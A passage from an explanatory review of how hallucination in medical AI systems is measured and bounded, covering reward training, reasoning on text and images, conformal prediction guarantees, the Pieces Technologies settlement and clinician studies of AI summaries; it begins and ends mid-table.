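| Before training | 42.0% | 6.38 | 0.69 | 9.8% |
| Reward for answers and general format | 50.4% | 6.85 | 1.21 | 15.0% |
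| Examples from a stronger model, then the same reward | 51.1% | 11.09 | 0.81 | 6.8% |
| Examples, then the new reward (Clinical-R1) | 53.1% | 12.95 | 0.76 | 5.5% |

Clinical-R1 produced about 10% more hallucinations per answer than the model before training, but the share of its claims that were hallucinated fell by almost half because it also made about twice as many accurate claims. This share is approximate because the judges counted accurate and hallucinated claims separately and may have left some claims out of both counts.

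Hallucinations per answer also rose on the other two question sets, from 0.40 to 0.66 on MedMCQA and from 0.69 to 0.79 on MedXpertQA. Gu and colleagues mostly compare Clinical-R1 with the versions that had the simpler reward, and it always had fewer hallucinations per answer than those versions. But much of that gain seems to come from the examples. When both versions had the examples, the new reward lowered hallucinations per answer only from 0.81 to 0.76 on MedQA and from 0.80 to 0.79 on MedXpertQA. On MedXpertQA, the share of claims that were hallucinated was slightly higher with the new reward (6.9% against 6.2%) because the model also made fewer accurate claims.

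No clinician rated the answers, and Gu and colleagues say that human evaluation is needed. But their results, obtained with different models and measures, support the finding in MedAgent-R1 that training for correct answers can make the accompanying text less reliable. Without the examples, a reward focused on correct answers raised hallucinations per answer on all three question sets.

### Why reasoning seems to help on text and hurt on images

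Developers can also try to reduce hallucination without further training, by asking a model to reason before it answers. In the current version of *Medical Hallucinations in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues tested 11 models on seven tasks in medical reasoning and biomedical information retrieval. Step-by-step reasoning significantly reduced hallucinations in 86.4% of the comparisons, after correction for multiple tests. For Gemini-2.5 Pro, accuracy rose from 87.6% to more than 97%.

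*Better Eyes, Better Thoughts* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found nearly the opposite on images. Asking seven vision-language models for step-by-step reasoning on five medical test sets, including VQA-RAD and PathVQA, lowered accuracy in 34 of the 35 combinations of model and test set. The average loss ranged from 1.4 points for Grok-4-Fast to 14.3 points for Hulu-Med-7B, a medical model.

The choice of models is unlikely to explain the whole difference. Wu and colleagues found losses in general, medical and commercial models, including Gemini-3-Flash, which fell from 72.1% to 67.0%. But the open models they tested were small and the commercial ones were lighter versions, so the strongest current models might behave differently. The two medical models lost the most, so the type of model may affect the size of the loss. Kim, Jeong and colleagues also found that medical models did worse,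 with a median of 51.3% of responses free of hallucinations, compared with 76.6% for general models.

The measures also differ. Wu and colleagues scored only the final answer, so an invented finding in the reasoning didn't lower the score if the answer was right. Kim, Jeong and colleagues define a hallucination as output that is incorrect, illogical or unsupported in ways that could alter clinical decisions. In practice, the two measures may be closer than these descriptions suggest, because the Gemini-2.5 Pro result is reported as accuracy. Still, higher accuracy doesn't always mean fewer hallucinations, since accuracy and hallucinations per answer rose together in Clinical-R1.

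Part of the loss on images might also come from the prompts. One prompt asked for "a single word or phrase", while the other asked for reasoning and a final answer of no specified length. If the scoring rejected longer answers to open questions, it would penalise reasoning even when the content was right. The same prompts improved Qwen3-VL's accuracy on five general sets, so they don't always cause a loss, although those sets may contain fewer open questions.

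The task is the most likely explanation. Wu and colleagues suggest that the model first turns the image into words and then reasons mainly from those words, so an early mistake carries through to the answer. A text question already gives the facts in words. To test this, they took questions from SLAKE, one of the medical sets, and gave the model the location of the relevant region and a description written by a stronger model.

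| Model | Direct answer | With reasoning | Direct answer, with both aids | Reasoning, with both aids |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 71.91% | 66.16% | 84.35% | 84.45% |
| InternVL3-8B | 73.99% | 68.71% | 85.11% | 85.29% |
| Lingshu-7B | 82.00% | 75.77% | 85.57% | 85.77% |
| Hulu-Med-7B | 87.37% | 63.24% | 88.50% | 77.85% |

With both aids, the loss from reasoning disappeared in three of the four models. Reasoning led by no more than 0.2 points, so the two methods were practically equal, although Wu and colleagues describe this as a reversal. The descriptions may also have revealed some answers, as the expert descriptions in S-Chain probably did. The result supports the view that perception causes much of the loss, but it doesn't show that better vision would make reasoning an advantage.

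When Wu and colleagues removed or blacked out the image, accuracy fell more with reasoning than with direct answers. They infer that direct answers depend more on patterns in the text. If so, asking for reasoning could lower accuracy while making the model rely more on the scan. But accuracy could also fall more with reasoning because a model that reasons may notice that the image is missing and decline to answer.

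A fairer comparison would give the same models the same cases in two forms, a scan and a radiologist's description, and score both the final answers and the individual statements. Kim, Jeong and colleagues conclude that written reasoning lets models check their own work, but even in this comparison, fewer hallucinations alone wouldn't show that self-checking was the reason. To test that, researchers would need to edit the reasoning and see whether the errors returned.

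### Fewer false findings or fewer findings

A radiology system can reduce its false findings simply by reporting less. Suppose system A states ten findings per report and system B states four, and 10% of each system's findings are false. On average, A then makes one false finding per report and B makes 0.4. For the table, also assume that each X-ray shows 12 findings worth reporting and that errors occur independently.

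| Measure | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| False findings per report | 1 | 0.4 |
| Reports with at least one false finding | 65% | 34% |
| Precision (share of stated findings that are true) | 90% | 90% |
| True findings per report | 9 | 3.6 |
| Recall (share of the 12 findings reported) | 75% | 30% |

The developer of system B could truthfully announce that false findings had fallen by 60% and that the share of reports with a false finding had fallen by almost half. But precision has not changed, so a statement in one of B's reports is no more likely to be true than one in A's. Deleting six findings at random from each of A's reports would produce the same results.

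Whether B is better depends on how harmful the two kinds of error are. Moving from A to B avoids 0.6 false findings per report but adds 5.4 omissions. If all findings are equally important, B is better only if a false finding does more than nine times as much harm as a missed one. That might be true of a false minor finding that would lead to risky surgery, but not of a missed pneumothorax. B would also look better if the four findings it kept were the most important ones, so a study should weight findings by clinical importance as well as count them.

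For comparison, a system that still stated ten findings, 9.6 true and 0.4 false, would have a precision of 96%. Its false findings would fall by as much as B's. A study can distinguish the two systems only if it also counts omissions, which requires a list of what should have been in the report. Reference reports provide that list only imperfectly.

MedAgent-R1 does better on this point than many studies. An F1 of 82.6 requires recall of at least 70%, so the model can't have lowered its fabrication rate just by dropping most of the important claims. There were still signs of the trade-off. When Chen and colleagues doubled the weight on support, F1 rose to 86.2, but accuracy fell by about one point and the model began to hedge.

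### Credit for declining to answer

Declining to answer also reduces false statements. Under ordinary accuracy scoring, a wrong answer and no answer both earn zero, so a model can only gain by guessing. Some benchmarks change this incentive. RadLE 2.0, a radiology benchmark, rewards abstention.

A simple rule of this kind, used here only as an illustration, gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −*p* for a wrong answer. A model that is right with probability *c* expects to earn *c* − *p*(1 − *c*) by answering, so it should answer only if

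*c* > *p* ÷ (1 + *p*).

The threshold is 50% with a penalty of 1 and 80% with a penalty of 4. Choosing the penalty therefore means judging how much worse a wrong diagnosis is than no diagnosis.

Suppose one version of a model answers all of 100 cases and gets 60 right. A more cautious version abstains on 30 cases, gets 50 right and gets 20 wrong. The cautious version gives half as many wrong answers, and its accuracy on the cases it answers is 71% rather than 60%, but it also withholds ten answers that would have been right. If a right answer earns one point, an abstention earns none and a wrong answer loses one, the cautious version scores 30 and the other scores 20. If a wrong answer loses only 0.25 points, the cautious version scores lower, with 45 against 50.

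A single score can't show whether the model learned to read scans better or only when to decline to answer, so a study should also report the share of cases the model answered and its accuracy on those cases.

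## What a guarantee of grounding can promise

A benchmark score can show that one version of a model makes fewer unsupported statements than another. Some researchers and companies go further and promise that a system guarantees factual output or eliminates hallucination. There are three kinds of these promises, and each needs different evidence.

A statistical bound limits how often a defined error happens over many cases, for example to at most one report in ten. A guarantee by construction follows from the system's design. For instance, a program that can only copy sentences from a patient's record can't output a sentence that the record doesn't contain. A promotional claim uses similar language without the conditions or data needed to check it. Such claims can lead to legal trouble. The Texas attorney general, for example, challenged the accuracy that Pieces Technologies had advertised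 to hospitals.

### How conformal prediction works

Conformal prediction is one way to get a statistical bound. It returns a set of possible answers large enough to contain an acceptable one with a chosen probability. For example, if a model gives a probability to each possible diagnosis for a chest X-ray and a hospital permits a 10% error rate, the method returns a set of diagnoses with at least a 90% chance of containing an acceptable one.

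1. Researchers collect 99 calibration cases, which are X-rays with known diagnoses that the model did not see in training.
2. They give each case a score, such as 1 minus the probability the model gave to the correct diagnosis. A high score means that the model did badly.
3. They sort the scores and take the 90th smallest as the threshold. Suppose it is 0.85.
4. For a new X-ray, the system returns every diagnosis that would score 0.85 or less, meaning every diagnosis with a probability of at least 15%.

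The set then contains the correct diagnosis with a probability of at least 90%. If the new case comes from the same source as the other 99, its score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. With any of the lowest 90 ranks, the score is no higher than the threshold, so the correct diagnosis is in the set. For *n* calibration cases and a permitted error rate *α*,

rank of the threshold = (*n* + 1)(1 − *α*), rounded up.

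With 99 cases, the lowest error rate that can be guaranteed is 1%, which requires setting the threshold at the highest score. Guaranteeing an error rate of 0.1% would need at least 999 cases.

The proof holds even if the model's probabilities are inaccurate, as they often are. *HalluCXR* (2026) reports that five of six leading vision-language models invented findings on normal chest X-rays while stating near-perfect confidence. Calibrating such a model would raise the threshold until the sets contained almost every diagnosis, so the bound would still hold but the sets would be too large to be useful.

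### Conditions on the bound

The new cases must resemble the calibration cases. Strictly, the cases must be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. Kontogeorgis and colleagues, who tested the method on generated X-ray reports, kept only each patient's earliest examination because several from the same person would violate this condition. A different scanner, a new hospital or an updated model could violate it too.

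The bound is also an average over patients. *Full Conformal Adaptation of Medical Vision-Language Models* (2025) writes it as

*P*(*Y* ∈ *C*(*X*)) ≥ 1 − *α*,

where *X* is the image, *Y* the correct label and *C*(*X*) the set, and notes that the probability covers the whole distribution of cases. Suppose 80% of a hospital's X-rays are routine and 20% come from intensive care. If the set contains the right answer for 95% of the routine X-rays and 70% of the others, the overall figure is exactly 90%. The bound holds, although it fails three in ten intensive-care patients.

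The 90% is also an average over possible calibration sets. With a particular set of 99 cases, the long-run figure could easily be 87% or 93%.

Finally, the bound covers only the chosen admissibility rule. If researchers use CheXbert labels to decide which reports are acceptable, they get a bound on label agreement, which did not track the radiologists' ratings.

### Filtering single claims

A set of diagnoses works when the answers come from a fixed list, but a report can be worded in countless ways. In *Towards Statistical Factuality Guarantee for Large Vision-Language Models*, Li, Yan and colleagues (2025) instead split each response into separate claims, use another model to score how well each claim matches the image, and delete the doubtful ones. In this invented calibration report, one of four claims is false.

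| Claim | Match with the image | True? |
|---|---|---|
| There is a small left effusion. | 0.8 | Yes |
| There is no pneumothorax. | 0.6 | Yes |
| The heart is enlarged. | 0.5 | No |
| There is an old rib fracture. | 0.3 | Yes |

To make this report free of errors, the filter has to delete every claim that scores 0.5 or less, including the true one about the fracture, so the report's own threshold is 0.5. The researchers find this threshold for each of 99 reports and again take the 90th smallest, say 0.7. The filter then keeps only the claims in any new report that score above 0.7, and at least 90% of filtered reports should contain no false claim.

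Li and colleagues tested three medical models on 500 chest X-rays from MIMIC-CXR, each from a different patient. The share of filtered reports that met the standard closely matched the chosen level for all three models.

The weak point is the standard, because GPT-4o counted a claim as correct only if the reference report directly supported it. A true finding that the radiologist left out would count as an error. "Decreased since previous" would count as correct if the radiologist wrote it, even though the model had no earlier image. Two people checked GPT-4o's labels on 1,182 claims about everyday photographs, with good agreement, but Li and colleagues report no such check for the X-rays.

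The method also ignores omissions and treats an empty response as free of errors, so a program that never wrote anything would always satisfy the bound. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they ignore omissions, and they report how often the system returns nothing. For MAIRA-2, a radiology model, allowing an error score of up to 3 per report instead of zero cut the share of empty responses by more than half. But a claim that contradicts the reference report scores exactly 3, so this looser bound would accept a report that puts an effusion on the wrong side.

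In the paper's best-known result, on everyday photographs, the filter reduced the share of LLaVA-1.5's responses with at least one error from 87.8% to 10.0%, according to the detailed results. The abstract describes these figures as the error rate of the model's claims, but they are not the share of claims that were false. The detailed results also allow an estimate of how much the filter deleted. The last three rows below are calculated from the reported recall and F1 scores, including those of a baseline that deleted claims at random, and assume that these scores were computed on all claims pooled together.

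| Measure | LLaVA-1.5 | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Responses with an error, before filtering | 87.8% | 49.3% |
| Responses with an error, after filtering | 10.2% | 9.7% |
| False claims that the filter deleted | 95.3% | 85.0% |
| Share of all claims that were false | about 33% | about 5% |
| Share of deleted claims that were false | about 34% | about 5% |
| Share of all claims that the filter deleted | about 90% | about 84% |

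If these estimates are right, the filter deleted true claims at almost the same rate as false ones and met the bound mainly by deleting nearly everything. The paper's random baseline looks much worse, but it deleted only 10% of claims. Deleting 90% at random would have removed about 90% of LLaVA-1.5's false claims, compared with 95% for the filter.

A better matching score would let the filter keep more true claims under the same bound. *IntroConformal* (2026) continues this line of work with "introspective signals". The bound still depends on the same conditions, however good the signals are.

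### Ten candidate reports and a 70% target

Conformal prediction can also return a set of whole reports, with a stated probability that at least one is acceptable. Kontogeorgis and colleagues tested two such methods, CLM and SCOPE-Gen, on the ten reports MedGemma wrote for each X-ray examination. They calibrated the methods on 196 examinations with CheXbert labels, then used radiologists' ratings of 97 others to measure how often a set contained an acceptable report.

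They first required a generated report to match the reference on every CheXbert label, but too few did. They then accepted any report with a CheXbert F1 of at least 0.4 and repeated the analysis with stricter thresholds. Each range in the table covers two versions of a method.

| Target and method | F1 of at least 0.4 | F1 of at least 0.5 | F1 of at least 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70%, SCOPE-Gen | 67–68% with 4.7–5.0 reports | 71% with 6.4–7.0 reports | No usable set |
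| 70%, CLM | 75–76% with 9.6–9.9 reports | No usable set | No usable set |
| 55%, SCOPE-Gen | 53–54% with 2.0–2.2 reports | 54–60% with 2.4–3.0 reports | 70–71% with 5.4–6.0 reports |
| 55%, CLM | 67–77% with 8.1–10.0 reports | 69–77% with 6.9–10.0 reports | 74–76% with 9.2–9.9 reports |

At the loosest threshold, CLM met the 70% target by returning nearly all ten reports. SCOPE-Gen returned about half as many and fell two or three points short. With only 97 examinations, chance could easily explain that gap. The shortfall also doesn't contradict the theorem, which covers the CheXbert rule used for calibration, not the radiologists' ratings.

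One version of CLM returned all ten of MedGemma's reports for every examination, and at least one was admissible for 77% of examinations. For the other 23%, none was admissible, so no method of choosing among the ten reports could have reached 80% on this set of examinations, however well calibrated.

Calibrating on the radiologists' ratings removes the mismatch between the two rules, but it leaves fewer cases. Kontogeorgis and colleagues randomly split the 97 rated examinations 100 times, using 77 for calibration and 20 for testing. With the 70% target, one version of SCOPE-Gen produced a usable set every time and reached 73% on average, but it needed 8.6 of the ten reports. The other version worked in only 31 of the 100 splits, and the two versions of CLM worked in six and three. Averages over so few successful runs are a poor guide to what a hospital would get from its own calibration.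 With the 55% target, SCOPE-Gen always worked and needed about three reports.

Even with a valid set, a radiologist still has to do much of the original task. The bound doesn't identify which report is acceptable, so the radiologist has to compare up to ten candidates with the X-ray, and all of them may be wrong. A set of two or three might save time, but at the 55% target it would often contain no acceptable report.

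### Guarantees by construction

A guarantee by construction can be sound and still cover very little. The program that copies sentences from the record could copy "no pneumothorax" from last year's report. The sentence would be in the record, as guaranteed, but it might be false today.

More ambitious systems let the model reason but try to restrict the premises it can use. In *Audit-of-Understanding*, Abdaljalil, Serpedin and colleagues (2025) do this for maths problems. The model lists the premises it needs, a validator marks each as supported or missing, and the model answers using only the supported ones. They prove that the probability of hallucination is zero if the validator is perfect.

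The proof relies heavily on its definition of a hallucination, which is an answer that depends on a premise the validator rejected. It assumes that the answer depends only on accepted premises, so the conclusion follows almost at once. Abdaljalil and colleagues note that an answer can still be wrong. Their system also doesn't enforce the assumption. Its final prompt includes the rejected premises and tells the language model not to use them, but the model may not follow that instruction.

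They also derive a bound for an imperfect validator. The part that concerns unsupported premises is

added risk ≤ Σ *β* × *P*(unsupported) × *P*(used),

where *β* is the chance that the validator accepts an unsupported premise, and the sum runs over all premises. Suppose an answer uses five premises, each has a 20% chance of being unsupported, and the validator misses 10% of unsupported ones. The added risk is then at most 5 × 0.1 × 0.2, or 10 percentage points. This is more useful than the zero, because it shows how accurate the validator has to be. The experiments measure accuracy on maths problems, however, and give no error rates for the validator, so nobody can fill in the formula for the tested system.

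In *FaithRL*, Gui, Li and colleagues (2026) build a similar idea into training. For text questions that require several linked facts, they reward reasoning steps that draw on the verified evidence and penalise steps that don't. In their theory, they assume that a model using only verified evidence never gives a hallucinated answer. They call this an idealisation and test it on 39,876 questions.

Before training, 14,355 responses used only the verified evidence, and about 89% of them avoided a hallucinated answer. After training, 10,208 responses used only that evidence, and 96% of them avoided a hallucinated answer. The assumption therefore failed in about 4% of the cases where its condition was met, and only about a quarter of all responses met that condition. The number of responses that met it also fell during training, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's finding that the share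 of supported steps rose from 51.4% to 82.5%.

Another language model judged which responses used only the evidence, and it may have wrongly flagged some exceptions and missed others. The trained model still hallucinated on an average of 7.3% of questions across three test sets, down from 16.2%. The evidence for this improvement comes from those tests, not from the theorem.

Applying this approach to scans would be harder. Each question Gui and colleagues used comes with a list of the facts needed to answer it. For a chest X-ray, the equivalent would be a verified list of everything relevant in the image, which is what the system is supposed to produce.

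### Medical systems that promise agreement or elimination

*Towards Responsible Multimodal Medical Reasoning via Context-Aligned Vision-Language Models* (Khan, Chhabriya and colleagues, 2026) describes a chest X-ray system that "enforces agreement across heterogeneous clinical evidence" before it draws a conclusion. Enforcing agreement would be a guarantee by construction, but the published algorithm contains no step that compares the sources. It turns image statistics, a summary of a Grad-CAM map and medical terms from the radiologist's report into text, adds the text to the prompt and lets the model answer. The final checks confirm that the output is in the right format, makes no definitive diagnosis and includes safety disclaimers.

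The sources are not independent either, because the medical terms come from the same report the model receives. The Grad-CAM map comes from a separate image classifier, so it doesn't show what the vision-language model relied on.

The abstract reports that hallucinated keywords fell from 1.14 to 0.25 per examination. The breakdown shows where the fall came from.

| What the model received | Hallucinated keywords per examination |
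|---|---|
| Image only | 1.14 |
| Image and image statistics | 1.11 |
| Image and Grad-CAM summary | 1.01 |
| Image, statistics and Grad-CAM summary | 0.60 |
| Image and radiologist's report | 0.25 |
| All of these | 0.28 |

The rate was lowest when the model was given the radiologist's report without the extra signals that are supposed to enforce agreement. Adding those signals raised the rate slightly, though they helped when the model had no report. The setup with the lowest rate can't replace the radiologist's report because it needs that report as input.

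Other parts of the design also failed to enforce their requirements. In a test on 50 examinations, the share of outputs with the mandatory safety note fell from 100% to 80% once the model received extra signals. Before that, the model had given the same uncertainty, 0.70, for every examination (a standard deviation of zero), which can't help a clinician decide which cases to check.

*Trustworthy AI for Medicine* (2025) promises hallucination "elimination" in its subtitle. It describes prompting GPT-4o to write false medical statements with errors that a medical professional would recognise. Good results on such statements would provide little evidence about errors that professionals miss. *MedMMV* (2025) offers "verifiable" clinical reasoning, but one of its checks is a language model instructed to look for fabricated information and state its confidence from 0 to 100%. This may catch many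 errors, but the error rates of this second model also need to be measured.

A test that finds no hallucinations is also not a guarantee. *AI-Generated Prior Authorization Letters* (2026) reports none in 135 letters asking insurers to approve treatment, but a sample that small can't rule out a rate of about 2%. The prompts also contained all the relevant clinical data, so the models had no gaps to fill. The paper acknowledges this limit and leaves open what would happen with incomplete records.

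### The evidence a guarantee would need

A guarantee of grounding has to define what counts as a hallucination. *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding* (2025) gives a usable definition for text, counting a response as hallucinated if it contains any claim that is medically false or that the input does not support. Whether the rate is measured per sentence or per note matters as much as the definition. *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (2026) cites a hallucination rate of 1.47% across 12,999 clinician-checked sentences. If errors were independent, a note of 30 such sentences would have a 36% chance of containing at least one.

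The claim also has to name a population, such as adults with frontal chest X-rays in an emergency department. A model that wrote "no pneumothorax" in every report would be right 99% of the time if 1% of patients had a pneumothorax, but 90% of the time if 10% did.

For scans, radiologists who don't know which system wrote a statement should check it against the image and, where one exists, a CT or follow-up. They should also record omissions, and the study has to account for the radiologists' own error rates.

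If the developer also claims that statements depend on the scan, researchers need to test whether the statements change when they edit the finding in the image, and edit another part of the image as a control, as in MedGround-Bench. A developer who claims only that statements match the image could skip these tests, but a model that relies on typical wording rather than the scan may fail when the mix of patients changes.

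The developer then has to state an upper limit on the error rate, with a confidence level, and not just the rate observed in one test. For a conformal method, Kontogeorgis and colleagues recommend reporting the target coverage, failed calibrations, the size of the sets and how often the model produces an acceptable report at all. They also want evidence that the admissibility rule still matches the relevant clinical outcome. Separate results for each patient group would show whether the method performs badly for some groups despite a good average.

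A bound from one hospital doesn't automatically apply to another. Each new site could label a few hundred of its own cases and calculate a new threshold. It would then need to keep checking a random sample, because a new scanner or model version can invalidate the calibration. Li and colleagues suggest updating the calibration set regularly, giving older cases less weight and screening out unfamiliar images.

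Few systems could meet all these requirements for a promise of zero hallucinations, but many could support a weaker guarantee. A developer might state that, on adult chest X-rays at a named hospital, at least 90% of filtered reports contain no finding that two radiologists reject. It might also give the share of claims the filter deletes and the share of examinations for which it returns nothing. A hospital could test this guarantee, compare it with a competitor's and notice when it stopped being true. It could also decide whether the filter deletes too much to be worth buying.

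A system could also make the weaker guarantee that its claims can be checked, rather than that they are true. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026) argues that researchers should worry less about eliminating hallucination than about making every claim traceable to evidence that someone can check. A system could guarantee that each statement links to an existing passage or a marked image region. Software can verify that the link works, but the clinician still has to judge whether the evidence supports the statement.

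A clinician who sees "90% guaranteed" next to a report could take it as the chance that this particular report is right, which a conformal bound does not provide. It is safer to give the figure to the people who buy and monitor the system than to show it beside an individual patient's result.

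## Evidence from products in use and from clinicians

In September 2024, Texas attorney general Ken Paxton announced a settlement with Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose software drafts summaries of hospital patients' records. The software doesn't read scans, but the case shows how much checking it would take to verify a very low advertised hallucination rate.

### The Pieces settlement

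Pieces had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 per 100,000. In the press release *Attorney General Ken Paxton Reaches Settlement in First-of-its-Kind Healthcare Generative AI Investigation* (2024), the Texas Attorney General's office alleged that the company's accuracy metrics were "likely inaccurate" and may have deceived hospitals. At least four major Texas hospitals were supplying patient data to Pieces. According to Healthcare Dive, the settlement also mentions a "critical hallucination rate" of less than 0.001%, which equals 1 per 100,000, although "severe" and "critical" suggest different levels of harm.

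Pieces denied wrongdoing and maintained that its error rate was accurate. In Legal Newsline's *AI company disputes AG Paxton's press release over agreement*, the company complains that the press release misrepresents the agreement. The settlement was an assurance of voluntary compliance and required no payment, although the Texas consumer protection law allows penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, according to the National Law Review. The settlement doesn't establish the true error rate, because the press release gives no alternative estimate and the attorney general's office did not answer Healthcare Dive's question about how it had investigated.

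Pieces must now disclose how it defines and calculates any such metric it uses in its marketing. It must also tell current and future customers about known harmful or potentially harmful uses of its products. These duties last five years, though Pieces can ask to end them after one. Under the Texas Business and Commerce Code's *Voluntary Compliance* section, failure to comply would be prima facie evidence that the company had broken the law. Law360's *Texas AG Wields Consumer Protection Law Against Tech Cos* (2026) describes other suits under the same law, against TikTok and the television maker Hisense, but they concern content shown to minors and data collection.

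The disclosure duties matter because the advertised number is hard to interpret without them. A press release from Pieces Technologies (2023) gives a severe hallucination rate of less than 0.1% and says that the company contractually guarantees a low rate. The top of the release gives the rate as "<.001", with no unit. This equals 0.1% if read as a fraction, but if read as a percentage it is 100 times lower and matches the rate in the settlement. The lower figure could reflect a better product or a different way of counting, and only the definition and method would show which.

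A spokesperson told Healthcare Dive that the company picks summaries at random, a second AI system flags any that may contain a severe hallucination, and a physician reviews the flagged ones. The physician never sees a severe hallucination that the second system misses. If that system catches 70% of them, the measured rate will be at most 70% of the true rate. To find out how many it misses, the company would also need physicians to read some of the unflagged summaries.

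### How many outputs a claim about rare errors needs

Suppose reviewers check *n* independent outputs and find no severe error. If the true rate is *p*, the probability of that result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* that makes this probability 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996. Finding no errors in 300 outputs supports a claim that the rate is below 1%, but not that it is zero. If there is one severe error, the 3 rises to about 4.7.

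| Claimed rate | Checks needed if reviewers find no severe error | Checks needed if they find one |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 |
| Below 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 470,000 |
| Below 1 in 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 | 4,700,000 |

A hospital could realistically check the claim that Pieces made in 2023. The later claim would need 300,000 checks. At ten minutes each, they would take one physician 50,000 hours, or about 25 years of full-time work. The last row shows the rate that the company's chief executive said in 2023 it was on track to achieve.

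Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports that Pieces has generated more than 5.4 million summaries. At 1 error per 100,000, these would contain about 54 severe hallucinations, and at 1 per 1,000 they would contain about 5,400. Individual users would struggle to notice the difference, because a doctor who carefully reads 500 summaries and finds no severe error can conclude only that the rate is probably below 0.6%.

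The figure of 300,000 is also a minimum. If reviewers catch only 80% of severe errors, they need 375,000 summaries. The summaries must be independent too, but the first million covered about 72,000 patients, or roughly 14 summaries each. A mistake about a patient's allergies could recur in all 14, so reviewers should count patients as well as summaries.

It would be cheaper to run the automated check on 300,000 summaries, have physicians review everything it flags, and use planted errors to correct the count for the errors it misses. This works only if the planted errors are as hard to detect as real ones.

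Asgari and colleagues found hallucinations in 1.47% of clinician-checked sentences. According to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, 44% of those hallucinations could have affected a patient's diagnosis or treatment. That is about one sentence in 155, so if errors are independent, 18% of 30-sentence notes would contain at least one. The sentences came from 18 experimental setups, some probably worse than a finished product. Still, the results suggest that for Pieces' rate of 1 severe hallucination per 100,000 summaries to be right, it would need either a vastly better system or a much narrower definition of "severe".

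### Summaries inside a hospital record

In an August 2026 preprint, Bodanki and colleagues report a much higher rate for a different product, Epic IP Insights, which summarises patients' notes in the Epic health-record system. They evaluated it across a group of seven hospitals and, according to Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026), examined 706 summaries from 445 patient encounters.

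They built an AI detector that splits each summary into small factual statements and flags hallucinated ones. They developed it on 30 summaries, then tested it on five more, where its decisions matched physicians' judgements on 96.95% of 295 statements. In the remaining 671 summaries, it flagged 11.79% of 40,452 statements.

The 12% figure is therefore a share of statements, not of summaries. Each summary had about 60 statements, of which the detector flagged about seven on average. The share of summaries with at least one flagged statement could be far higher than 12%, depending on how the flagged statements are spread across summaries. Yesil Science calls these statements "fabricated", but it doesn't give the preprint's definition of a hallucination or the share of them that could have harmed a patient. The 12% figure can't be compared with the Pieces rate, which counts only severe errors.

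The detector and the physicians agreed on 96.95% of statements and disagreed on nine. If the same pattern held elsewhere, the true rate would be between about 8.7% (if all nine were false alarms) and about 14.8% (if all nine were missed hallucinations). The uncertainty is larger than this range, because five summaries are a small sample and the detector may do worse on other kinds of patient. Much of the agreement could also be due to chance, since if 12% of statements were hallucinated, a detector that never flagged anything would still agree with the physicians on 88% of statements.

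The tool used only 5.8% of the available notes on average, which Yesil Science calls cherry-picking. Hospital notes often repeat one another, so a good summary may not need most of them, but the tool could miss an important one. If it uses an early note that lists a blood thinner and skips a later one in which a doctor stopped the drug, the summary will be out of date. Whether a detector flags the error depends on which notes it checks.

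Bodanki and colleagues also generated 385 summaries a second time, and only 37.9% of the pairs had the same meaning. Two doctors who request a summary of the same patient may therefore read different things. Most of the second versions weren't necessarily badly wrong, because each summary has about 60 statements and one changed detail might be enough to make a pair differ.

In the accompanying survey, 97.8% of clinicians found the tool easy to use, and 45.9% felt comfortable relying on its output with little verification. Yesil Science interprets the second figure as a sign of scepticism. It is also worrying, because clinicians who are comfortable with little verification may not notice the statements that the detector flagged.

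### Errors that nobody notices

Studies of working products can reveal extra work for clinicians that benchmark scores leave out. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes an analysis of 146,000 online conversations between 10,105 patients and their primary care doctors. The researchers compared AI-drafted replies with real ones and concluded that doctors may spend longer correcting a draft than writing their own. *Artificial Intelligence-Generated Electronic Medical Record Summarization in Breast Surgical Oncology* reports on a clinic pilot of GPT-4o. The summaries were clear and accurate overall, but clinicians had to correct errors in 40% of cases, and the summaries lacked thoroughness in 45%. The pilot did not clearly show that the tool reduced mental effort.

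Corrections and complaints include only the errors that someone noticed. Suppose an old version of a tool makes 100 errors, and doctors notice and report 60. A new version makes the same 100 errors in smoother prose, and doctors notice and report 40. Reports have fallen by a third, but patients are no safer. Surveys that ask clinicians whether they have encountered hallucinations, such as the one by Kim, Jeong and colleagues, also miss the errors that clinicians didn't notice.

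In *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record-Based Large Language Model*, Small, Austrian and colleagues (2025) used an AI tool in Epic to summarise 100 general medicine admissions at NYU Langone Health in New York. They gave resident physicians (doctors in training) both AI and physician-written summaries to edit. Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’* reports that the residents changed a smaller share of the AI text, but senior physicians found more inaccuracies in the summaries that began as AI drafts. The residents may have trusted polished text too readily, and they may also have edited the physician-written summaries more for style. Either explanation would make the amount of editing a poor measure of errors.

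Light editing isn't good evidence of accuracy, since the NYU results show that few edits and many errors can occur together. In the 2023 press release from Pieces Technologies, a hospital executive cites the low percentage of edits as support for the product.

A second, independent reviewer makes it possible to estimate how many errors both reviewers missed. If one reviewer finds 20 errors, another finds 15, and 10 appear on both lists, the estimated total is 20 × 15 ÷ 10, or 30. Together they found 25, so about five remain. This estimate will usually be too low for hallucinations, because an error convincing enough to fool one reviewer is likely to fool the other.

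### Whether written reasoning helps radiologists

Clinicians' performance can also show whether explanations are useful. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 101 radiologists in the United States each diagnosed the same 20 cases. Each case had a short description and at least one CT or MRI image. The researchers randomly assigned the radiologists to work alone or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4, a much older model than today's best: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses (a differential diagnosis), or step-by-step reasoning and a diagnosis.

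| Output shown | Radiologists | GPT-4's own accuracy | Gain over radiologists without AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
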